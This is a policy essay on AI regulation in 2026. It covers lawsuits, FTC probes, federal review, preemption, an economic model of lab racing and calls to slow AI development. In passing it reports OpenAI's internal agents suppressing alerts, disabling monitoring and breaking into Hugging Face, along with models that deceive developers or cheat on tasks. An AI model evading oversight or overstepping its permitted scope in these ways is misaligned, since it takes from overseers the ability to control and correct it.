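California's lawsuit over OpenAI's safety claims relies on laws older than SB 53. On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its models' break-in at Hugging Face. He alleges that it created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He says OpenAI assured the public that its tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that its agents had got out.

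Bonta can seek more under these laws than he could under SB 53. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. Neither news account mentions a claim under SB 53.

The break-in may not have been a "critical safety incident" under that law. Three of the four kinds require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and nobody has reported any of these. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and the developer was not testing for that behaviour. OpenAI could dispute each part of that definition. The Assembly's analysis confirms that late amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm, so lawmakers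 deliberately left out many near misses.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found. It also pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports it had published since the break-in.

Bonta has used some of OpenAI's own disclosures against it. According to the Associated Press, his complaint cites the company's disclosure in October that agents working inside it had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, as well as its research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If candid reports supply evidence for lawsuits, labs have less reason to publish them, and the three-lab example shows how such a disincentive can keep a lab with fairly good results from publishing them. Bonta can answer that the problem is the conduct OpenAI disclosed, and that he also accuses the company of a lack of transparency.

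### Federal investigators and shareholders

In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It can do this without any law on AI. CBS News reported that the commission wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the commission had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies.

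These disclosures go to officials, and the public will probably see little of them unless the commission sues or settles. They could still affect what labs publish, because a lab that knows investigators can compare its system card with its internal emails has a good reason to make them match.

Shareholders have stronger rights than customers. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the company's registration statement misstated an important fact or left out one needed to keep the statement from being misleading. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive. Damages can't exceed what they paid, but Anthropic raised $81 billion in November, so a serious falsehood in its filing could cost far more than SB 53's penalty.

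Anthropic's filing discloses information that no safety law requires, such as its dependence on a few large customers. The company has also warned that the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

But a registration statement exists to protect investors. If a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that mostly hurts other people, investors need to know about the lawsuits, lost customers and government orders that might follow, not about the victims. Securities law therefore leaves out much of the risk to other people. The state laws, by contrast, don't count any fall in share prices as damage.

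### The attempt to override the states

The Trump administration wants a single, lighter national standard. In December 2025, the president signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

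An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the administration has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law, or persuade Congress to pass a new federal law that overrides it. Congress has been reluctant to do so. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft bill, is a more recent attempt to resolve the issue through federal law.

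Bonta has opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). In September he joined attorneys general from both parties in asking Congress to regulate large AI models. At the start of December 2026, SB 53 was still in force and the other two laws were still due to take effect.

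A lab that reports incidents within 72 hours, writes a detailed framework and hires an auditor will meet most of the requirements in all three states. Opponents of state laws usually complain of a "patchwork" of rules, and Levi and colleagues also use the word, but it doesn't describe these three laws very well. OpenAI has endorsed their common template as the basis for a national standard and calls the approach "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

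Each state law also lets a lab satisfy the state's incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard, if state officials approve that standard. Illinois requires the standard to include independent audits. A federal law that overrode the state laws without replacing them would be a greater danger to disclosure, because labs would then publish only what they chose to. The federal review could not make up for that loss while its framework is secret.

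### When officials learn what the public does not

Confidential reports to officials can add to public disclosure, because labs will tell a regulator things they would not publish. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a combination of the two, in which companies disclose the evidence behind their safety practices and government bodies can verify it.

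In at least one case, lawmakers replaced public disclosure with confidential disclosure. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have made labs publish their risk assessments for models they use internally. According to the Assembly's analysis, lawmakers removed that duty and instead required labs to send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

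The public will get yearly summaries of the incident reports, without company names. California's are due from January 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois's from 2029. Because the summaries cover only a handful of labs, officials may have to leave out most of the detail to keep the companies anonymous.

Under two provisions of SB 53, federal secrecy could reduce what Californians learn. A lab may redact its published documents to protect national security, though it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a lab and a federal agency. If a testing agreement with CAISI counted as such a contract and had strict confidentiality terms, a lab might argue that it could not publish the testers' findings. That argument is untested, and it would not excuse the lab from publishing its own results.

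Otherwise, federal review and state disclosure are separate. Even when federal officials examine a model before release, California still requires the lab to publish a report on the day it deploys the model. The report must state how much outside evaluators were involved, which may be the public's best chance of learning of a federal review.

### Models that stay inside the lab

The law doesn't require a transparency report for a model used only inside a lab. A lab could spend a year using such a model to write code, run experiments and train its successor without telling the public that the model exists. This matters more now that Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly have internal models far more powerful than the ones they sell.

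The state laws require large developers to explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must also send officials regular summaries, but California's law requires only a summary of "any assessment" the developer has made and doesn't specify what an assessment should contain.

Charnock and colleagues propose what labs should report about models that do sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research, safety testing or running the training systems. If a lab will answer only a few questions, they would start with these:

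- What worrying behaviour does it watch for, and what will it do if it finds some?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of the changes to its training systems does a human expert review, and how?

Under the proposal, a lab would provide an update every 90 days, or sooner if its use of the models changes significantly. The public would get a general summary, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the details.

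Outside reviewers can find problems in labs' internal systems. David Rein of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. METR later examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a joint report on their risks. All four took part voluntarily, and xAI was not among them.

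Some disclosures could make the race worse. If a lab revealed that it had moved much of its computing power from customers to its own AI research, rivals might rush to do the same. Charnock and colleagues recommend sharing such figures only with regulators or with evaluators bound by confidentiality agreements. A summary of safeguards carries less of this risk because it reveals little about how far ahead the lab is.

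They also think that labs have only weak incentives to mislead, because a published framework gives regulators a record to hold against them later. That is too optimistic for internal models. The record helps only if someone outside the lab eventually learns what happened inside, and customers can't find out by using a model they have never seen. For now, outsiders depend mostly on employees who are willing to speak up and labs that choose to let evaluators in. Starting in 2028, Illinois's auditors will be able to check whether labs have followed their own rules for internal models.

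## Which companies gain or lose from government review

State disclosure laws require much the same paperwork from every large developer. Federal review before release affects competition more directly, because it can change which lab's model reaches customers first, even if officials treat every lab alike.

### What a 30-day delay costs

Suppose Lab A finishes a new model 60 days before Lab B finishes an equally good one. If officials delay A's release by 30 days but don't delay B's, A's lead shrinks to 30 days. If A had been only 20 days ahead, it would launch 10 days after B.

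| A's lead without review | Only A waits 30 days | Both wait 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 30 days ahead | 60 days ahead |
| 20 days | 10 days behind | 20 days ahead |

A fixed delay can cost a lab the same amount of money whether its lead is long or short. Suppose that whichever of two labs, A and B, is alone in selling a new ability takes $10 million a day from the other, and that review delays only A, by 30 days. With a 60-day lead, A gains $300 million instead of $600 million. With a 20-day lead, A loses $100 million instead of gaining $200 million. The delay costs A $300 million in both cases.

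Government review costs a lab with a narrow lead more if launching first has value of its own, for example because customers sign yearly contracts with the first lab to offer the new ability. If those contracts are worth $200 million, the lab with the 20-day lead loses them too, which brings its total loss to $500 million. The lab with the 60-day lead still launches first and gets the contracts.

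The American labs are so close in performance that a delay from government review could change which one leads. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in Artificial Analysis' index 12 days before Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which overtook it. If officials had delayed Carbon by 30 days but not Fable 5.2, Google's model would never have led.

Government review may delay a leading lab but not its rivals, because the leader's model may be the only one that qualifies. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the August framework asks to review closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. People familiar with the framework expected this to include the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not those from Meta or SpaceX, which now owns xAI. If officials raise the standard as the leaders improve,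 a rival could match a leader's reviewed model a few months later without facing review itself.

Government review adds less delay for a lab that spends weeks on safeguards before release than for one that would otherwise release immediately, because the review can run alongside the safeguards work.

### Small firms and early customers

Legal and testing costs depend only partly on a company's size. If preparing for review and answering officials' questions costs $20 million a year, that is about 0.06% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2026, but 40% of revenue for a startup that brings in $50 million a year.

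Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, made this argument against a compulsory approval scheme before Trump signed the June order. He added that companies would make their products more alike to satisfy the reviewers, and so compete in fewer ways. The first argument is weaker against the current review, because few startups can build a model above the hacking threshold.

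The choice of trusted partners can matter to companies of any size because those partners are also early customers. A bank that gets a model a month early can repair its software before other banks do, and the lab gets a month of revenue and feedback from the bank. If officials reject a customer the lab proposed, that customer may buy from a rival. Even labs that choose their own partners face awkward decisions, as when Anthropic included Google, a direct competitor, among the companies it gave early access to Mythos.

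In June, while officials were deciding who could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the former Biden adviser Saif Khan told Politico that there was an "almost complete moratorium" on new releases. He expected it to start seriously hurting the labs' revenue, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). The restrictions ended within two weeks, too soon to properly test his prediction.

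### Smaller labs and the open-model exemption

In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were present when officials explained the framework in August. Smaller labs and developers of open models worried that big companies were shaping the rules in private and that the result would entrench closed models. Nolan doesn't name any of these labs, so it is hard to tell how many shared the concern.

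Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were reportedly exempt from government review, which left companies that work with them unsure whether they could submit one voluntarily. Some observers thought the exemption would help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer obstacles. Others feared it would hurt those companies, because customers might prefer closed models they regard as "government-approved".

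Because of the exemption, closed-model companies may have to wait to launch while an open competitor can launch at any time. Open models are probably only months behind the best closed ones and cost much less to use, according to CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026). An executive at Mistral, a French company that makes open-weight models, told CNN that banks and other regulated businesses are especially keen on open models because they can use them to build their own security tools.

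The same businesses are also the most likely to value a government check. But a review can't reassure customers who never hear about it, so closed labs would gain most by advertising their reviews, as Google did with 3.5 Flash Cyber.

The exemption also covers Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The newspaper calls this a setback for Amodei, who wants compulsory reviews of both open and closed models.

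That position suits Anthropic commercially. In July, the chipmaker Nvidia organised an open letter defending open-weight models. Masnick (2026) points out in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that OpenAI and Google signed a few days late and Anthropic did not sign. Anthropic had no open-weight models to defend. There is still a good safety argument for reviewing open-weight models, since users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards.

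### Could officials use review to punish one company?

A government that can block a lab's revenue can demand concessions. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) fears that officials would begin by asking for safeguards against hacking and later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. He cites China, which made internet companies register their algorithms in 2022 and later refused to approve AI services until it was satisfied with their ideology. China's system is compulsory, though, and Loesel supports voluntary testing by CAISI.

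Anthropic has particular reason to worry because it was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. It had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* mentions that the administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026. The Pentagon also designated it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that could endanger military systems.

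Two courts have reached opposite results under different laws. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld another 2–1. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

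The government's argument has some merit, because a commander who relies on a model needs to know that its maker won't change it or switch it off during an operation the maker dislikes. But any company that runs a model on its own servers could do this, so the argument doesn't explain why the government should treat Anthropic differently, unless Anthropic's request for limits made it seem more likely to interfere.

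The California ruling gives reason to fear that officials would use review in the same way, but there is no good evidence that they have. In June officials treated Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI, but Anthropic had reportedly refused to pause its release, while OpenAI complied. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 without any publicly known obstruction.

Fear of retaliation can change what labs do even if officials never retaliate. In June, industry representatives told Politico that they hesitated even to press the White House for clearer rules, in case it responded with export controls. An adviser to several frontier labs said they seemed to be "walking on eggshells". A lab that fears retaliation may also be slow to complain if officials favour a competitor.

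### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules or officials that are supposed to restrain it. The Townhall opinion article *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser and now co-chairs his science and technology council, has criticized Anthropic on these grounds since at least October 2025, when he accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. When Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace in September 2026, Sacks told them to slow down without new rules, arguing that their two companies already set the pace.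 Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post at length.

After Amodei outlined a law in November, David Sacks wrote that big labs could absorb the fixed costs but that companies with many small custom models could not (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He also objected to a threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about a hundredth of what the leading models take to train (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

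Critics who want stricter regulation make a similar charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei's concern about AI is sincere but argues that he wants the government to impose testing and auditing practices that Anthropic already follows. Such a rule would cost Anthropic little and its rivals more. This criticism would hold even if the law exempted every startup.

Anthropic replies that its proposals spare small companies. Jack Clark, a co-founder, said in 2025 that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit the whole industry. In November, Amodei again said the law should apply only to frontier companies, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports.

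### Who would pay

Anthropic's legislative proposal mostly supports its reply on startups. The *Advanced AI Framework*, which it proposed in June (Anthropic, 2026), would cover only developers that pass the 10²⁵ threshold and have either AI revenue above $500 million a year or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. A startup with $50 million in revenue would be exempt unless its research budget exceeded that $1 billion threshold.

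Anthropic has also raised its proposed revenue threshold. In 2025, the company's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* suggested about $100 million, which would have included many more firms. A company that wanted to burden startups would have had little reason to raise the threshold.

In October, Sacks said that a draft bill from Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The revenue threshold in the June proposal would rise with inflation but not automatically with the industry's growth. A startup whose revenue grew 14-fold in a year, as Anthropic's did, would go from $50 million to $700 million. It could then afford lawyers, but $20 million in compliance costs would still take about 3% of its revenue, a much larger share than Anthropic would pay.

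The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, would put the heaviest burden on the largest companies. It would require licensed outside organisations to continuously assess the models of companies that have more than $5 billion in revenue and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years. Other large developers would have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. In *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, Amuse on X accepts that these tiers protect small labs but worries about a shortage of qualified assessors. If appointments take months, a growing company could run out of money while it waits.

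Townhall's complaint about liability is weaker. Townhall argues that Anthropic prefers audits because their cost is fixed, while liability for harm grows with what a product does, and notes that Amodei's September essay didn't mention liability. But Anthropic had written in June that complying with a federal law should not give companies immunity. Amodei repeated the point in November, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

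The charge fits better where the labs ask for protection from government. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's proposal for a federal law describes how the law would override state laws in far more detail than how officials would test models. If Congress passed such a law before anyone had worked out the tests, the labs would be freed from state laws long before they faced demanding federal rules.

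Anthropic's draft bill would also override some state laws. It would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could act, and that it would have to persuade a federal judge. Officials probably could not repeat the June suspension under those rules.

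Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the bill's threshold would leave the government unable to act against many smaller dangers. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic is more afraid of enforcement against itself than of the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone.

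Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, gives a more sympathetic explanation for the FRONTIER Act's limits on the power to shut down models. He says a president who disliked a particular lab could abuse that power more easily than most others in the bill. That concern is reasonable after the Pentagon dispute, but it doesn't explain why the bill should also override state disclosure laws, which give the president no power.

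Anthropic has also sometimes made commercial sacrifices that no law required. Amodei says it has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. His main example is Mythos, which Anthropic held back from February to June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of Anthropic's later six-week training delay, because nobody outside the company can check the original date or the new one. Anthropic could sincerely want to slow down and still benefit from a law that made its rivals wait too.

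### Would review hand the lead to China?

Sacks told CBS News that China would "race ahead" if American labs paused all development, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. He has made the same argument against compulsory testing before release, comparing it to waiting at the DMV, the office that issues driving licences, and predicting, "China's gonna win if we do this", as Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him. But a review before release would only delay the sale of new models, without stopping labs from building better ones as a pause would.

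Estimates of the American lead vary. Amodei says it is rarely more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Townhall says that Meta's open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. That suggests a smaller lead if the best Chinese open models are at least as good as Meta's. Both figures are imprecise. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which made investors less confident that the American lead would last.

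A 30-day delay would cut a four-month lead by a quarter, and the six-to-twelve-month lead Amodei estimates by between a sixth and a twelfth. If American labs released every model 30 days late but kept developing at the same speed, a 120-day lead in released models would fall to 90 days and stay there.

The delays would add up if each review also held back work on the next model. Over four models in a row, the labs would lose 120 days and their whole lead. The effect of review therefore depends on whether a lab can keep using a model while officials test it. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its own systems, so losing access to the newest version could slow the company's research.

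The executive order doesn't restrict labs' internal use of their models. But Nolan cites an Axios report that, under the framework, labs would keep submitted models in high-security environments and limit their employees' access to them. If this means that staff can't use their own model for 30 days, review would slow development as well as release, though staff could keep working with an earlier version. The limit might instead apply only to the copy under test, but the framework is secret, so it's hard to know.

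Lost foreign sales are a more immediate problem. The risk-analysis company RANE warned after the June restrictions that limits on American models could help Chinese developers sell theirs abroad. A foreign company that can't get an American model can download a Chinese one the same day, and it may not switch back. But a delay may also slow Chinese labs, because they can't train their models on an American model's answers until it is on sale.

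In response to the argument about China, Amodei says the United States can restrain Chinese labs in other ways, such as tighter controls on advanced chips, and has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. This argument is more convincing for a 30-day review than for one that officials can extend without limit. Labs pay for chips partly with revenue from customers, so a long enough release delay would eventually slow their research, even if employees could use the model throughout.

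## Whether common rules can slow the race

A rule that delays every lab equally doesn't change their order, so the leading lab can obey it without losing its lead. Gan's November 2026 model estimates how much such a rule could achieve compared with one lab slowing down alone.

### The parts of Gan's model

Gan follows three identical labs through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can do the work of a machine learning engineer and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab's computing power doubles every six months and is divided among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. At full speed, 45% goes to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research. The takeoff then lasts 18 months.

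Progress accelerates because better models help with the research. A lab at full speed takes about 15 months to get halfway and three months to do the rest. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger comes in that second half.

The danger is a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. Part of it comes from having a powerful model in use, and part comes from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge reduces both:

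danger per month = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger from the model in use, k is the danger added by each unit of progress, v is the speed of progress, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the 5% level adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the danger at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been.

Suppose the danger is 4% a month, with 2% from h and 2% from k × v, the part caused by capability research. A year of safety research lowers the total to about 1.4% a month. If the lab also stops capability research, k × v drops to zero and the total falls to 0.7%.

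Slowing down also adds some danger, because people spend more months exposed to models that are already dangerous. It is worthwhile only if the labs learn enough about safety in the extra time. In Gan's calibration, if safety research taught the labs nothing, delay would add to the danger, and even a common rule would not slow them down.

In the last part, the labs compete for a commercial prize, which Gan sets at three times the value a losing lab keeps. A lab's chance of winning depends on when it finishes the takeoff relative to its rivals. If all three labs are level, each has a one-in-three chance, while a lab a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three.

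### Why one lab's restraint achieves less

Suppose each of the three racing labs expects to earn $100 billion, after allowing for the chance of a catastrophe. With Gan's figures, a lab that slows down enough to finish a month later loses about $2.5 billion because it is less likely to win, and $0.25 billion because its profits arrive later. It gains about $2.75 billion from the reduced danger of its own research. The lab just breaks even, so it has no reason to slow down.

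If all three finish a month later, their chances of winning stay the same. Each gains about $8.25 billion from the reduced danger at all three labs and loses $0.25 billion. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint earnings would extend the delay until each lab's gain from another month fell to $0.25 billion.

| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
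|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows down alone | 0.06% at that lab, 35% at the others | Differs by lab | 57% |
| Common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| No advantage in finishing first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule without a time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If one lab slows down alone, risk falls by only 27% as much as it would if the same limit bound all three labs. A voluntary promise by all three would not last either, because each lab would gain by secretly speeding up again.

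The last row of the table describes something close to a halt in capability research. It would add 51 months to the takeoff, while most estimates put the American lead over China at a year or less. Gan's model leaves out foreign labs, so it cannot be used to predict what would happen if Chinese companies continued that research. The rule that adds at most 12 months is more realistic, but it still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

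### How far to trust the numbers

The main inputs are judgments about a scenario, not measurements. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the number of labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. When he lowers the chance of catastrophe under racing to 25%, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%, and the gap between racing and the rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

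Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then works out how much finishing first must matter to them for them to choose that. The model therefore can't show that competition makes real labs devote that much to it.

The calibration breaks down in four situations, in which no strength of competition would make labs settle on 50%:

- The takeoff at full speed takes less than about 13 months.
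- The chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%.
- A 12-month pause for safety research at the start would still leave a chance of catastrophe above about 49%.
- More than about 79% of the danger comes from having models in use, rather than from training stronger ones.

The first two are quite plausible. Median forecasts from the AI Futures Project's model for this stretch of progress range from 9 to 18 months. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers in which the median estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 5% to 10%, but he argues that his figure should be higher because it assumes a takeoff at full speed.

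The race could continue even if the calibration breaks down. If finishing first matters as much as it does in the main case, labs facing a 9- or 12-month takeoff race even harder, putting 95% of their computing power into capability research. If the danger is very low, impatience and the hazard externality are enough to push that share past 50%, even when labs aren't competing to finish first.

### What six companies signed at the White House

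On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) names Sam Altman instead of Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign.

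The accord is one page long. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes four layers of controls and audits:

- Internal controls monitor models during training and use for dangers such as hacking and biological or chemical threats, and stop them from getting into systems they should not enter.
- An internal team makes sure that these controls work and fixes any problems.
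- An independent outside auditor checks them as well.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The findings go to the company's directors. Gan points out that companies don't have to publish them, and none of the four layers involves sending them to officials. The accord also sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories wrote only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. The companies have since accepted deadlines for hiring auditors and setting up minimum controls, but the deadlines are also voluntary.

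The accord does not limit how fast a lab can develop its models. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that companies can still define the scope of their own oversight.

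Gan expects no slowdown from the accord, because each lab would still gain just as much from speeding up. Audits could still reduce the danger by making labs work harder on safety. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety research instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. Labs would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, which limits the reduction. If a common rule limited capability research as well, the chance would fall to 4.1%.

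A 21-percentage-point reduction would still be a great achievement for an audit. The true benefit of such a large increase in safety research might be greater, because a lab that used 25% of its computing power for safety and 75% for capability research would have none left for customers. Gan leaves income from customers out of the labs' calculations, but real labs need it to pay for chips, so they could not speed up that much. But the accord does not require a fivefold increase in safety research.

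Audits can also find faults unrelated to computing power, such as a broken alarm or a gap in a test environment. Gan's model does not measure this. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for every frontier developer, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that their behaviour is getting harder to understand. If she is right, labs will increasingly need outside checks, whether or not those checks slow them down.

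### The labs' own calls for a slower pace

By the time companies signed the accord, many of their employees had asked for something stronger. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, AI workers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

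The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building its successors. CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presents this as a call to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) more accurately describes it as a request for the means to slow down if that becomes necessary.

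OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company. Its statement, which appears in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, said the world may at some point need to pace AI progress and that OpenAI hoped to contribute to government-led work. Altman said in a podcast interview that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to prepare for new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

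Amodei had been asking for binding rules since June, when he called for compulsory testing and a legal power to block dangerous releases (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*). On 12 September he went further and called for slower progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown a swarm of agents attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

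He argues that the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak to reveal much about how dangerous ones would behave. Researchers can now study deception and cheating in real systems, and he thinks an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk. Delay is worthwhile in Gan's model because of the same assumption, that safety researchers will learn something useful in the time they gain.

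The essay sets out three steps. First, each lab would let outside evaluators work inside the company. Second, labs in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, those countries' governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. A lab can take only the first step alone, and Anthropic committed to it immediately.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals that day. Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The accord he signed 17 days after the essay does not limit the rate of progress.

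In November, Amodei proposed five principles for a law: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. A speed limit could require a lab to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause.

A wait like this is a modest common rule. If a lab built four much stronger models in a row, it would wait 8 to 12 months in total, which at most would match Gan's rule that adds up to 12 months. The real delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the older model while they waited. But an outsider could check a waiting period much more easily than the exact share of computing power used for capability research.

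### Evaluators inside the labs

Someone has to check that labs keep to any limit on speed. Testers who receive a finished model a few weeks before release can't tell from it whether the lab is already training the next one or whether staff ignored a warning six months earlier.

An embedded evaluator could check whether a lab keeps its safety commitments. Amodei proposes giving this role to a team from an organisation such as METR. The team would also report incidents and help judge whether the training process is producing models that do what people want. If the lab had promised to wait 90 days before using a new model for research, the team could check the lab's internal records to see whether it had waited.

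Embedded evaluators can also catch problems earlier. If they see during training that the lab is accidentally rewarding cheating, they can warn the staff before they have spent months on the model. A reviewer who discovers that a finished model cheats on its tasks can only recommend more safeguards or a later release.

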